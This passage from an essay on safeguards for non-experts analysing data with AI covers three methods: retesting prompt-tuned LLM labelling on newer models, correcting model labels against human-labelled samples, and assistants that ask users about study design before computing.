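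They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which should be none. The other was how often the second of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be about half the time. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it moved the answer at least three percentage points in the direction they wanted. On the next model, the hack failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. It also failed in six of seven cases in a test they had preregistered.

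The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because many of the "hacks" may have been flukes. A model that guessed at random would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. If it did so once, it would fail to repeat the result 69% of the time, which is close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. The protocol does stop flukes, but so would almost any fresh test, and the result is weaker evidence about prompts that consistently push a model towards one answer.

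The method requires a fairly short wait. During the study period, someone who registered on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next suitable model. The method detected real effects in the diaries about as well as rerunning the old model would have. It doesn't help if the old and new models make the same mistake, and Thomas and colleagues tested it only on labelling, not on whole analyses.

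### Correcting the labels

Another way to deal with bad labels is to have people label a random sample of the same kind of text and measure how far the model is off. In its simplest form,

corrected share = model's share + average of (human label − model's label),

where a right-wing sentence counts as 1 and any other as 0. Suppose a model labels 60% of 200 sentences from a party's manifesto as right-wing, when the true share is 50%. People then label a separate sample of 50 sentences, and the model turns out to have wrongly called five of them right-wing. The average difference is −0.10, so the corrected share is 50%.

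The correction is uncertain because it rests on 50 sentences. The margin of error grows from about 7 percentage points to about 11, which makes a real difference between two parties harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of sampling and correction and found this trade-off. The best-known corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no AI labels still led to a wrong conclusion for about 20% of hypotheses.

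This safeguard is attractive to non-experts because it uses knowledge they already have. A political scientist who can't judge a regression can still tell whether a sentence favours lower taxes. The correction takes some statistics, though an assistant could do the arithmetic.

### Assistants that ask first

An assistant could also ask about the user's question and the study design before it computes anything. For the Notre Dame scores, it only needs to ask whether each man was matched with a particular woman, which the user can answer without knowing what a paired test is. This is the only one of the seven safeguards that starts with the user's question, so it has the best chance of catching a wrong question.

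Nobody seems to have properly tested an assistant that questions its users about their analysis, and Zhu's instructions for one have not been evaluated. Bo and colleagues' experiment with a correcting chatbot suggests that novices can benefit when an assistant challenges them, but that chatbot had help from a model with access to the solutions. Virk and Liu's mixed results suggest that the questions should be about the data and the purpose of the analysis, because their participants struggled to compare technical methods.

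Users may not like the questions. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which prompting people to think harder made them rely less on bad AI advice, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The non-statisticians who saw REX in the 1980s also wanted to make fewer decisions.

The benefit would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could give non-experts the sixteen scores and a description of how the people were chosen that mentions the matching in passing. A random half would use an assistant that asks about the design first, and the rest would use the same assistant without the questions. The researchers could then count how many people in each group got .11 instead of .02, and how many gave up before getting an answer.
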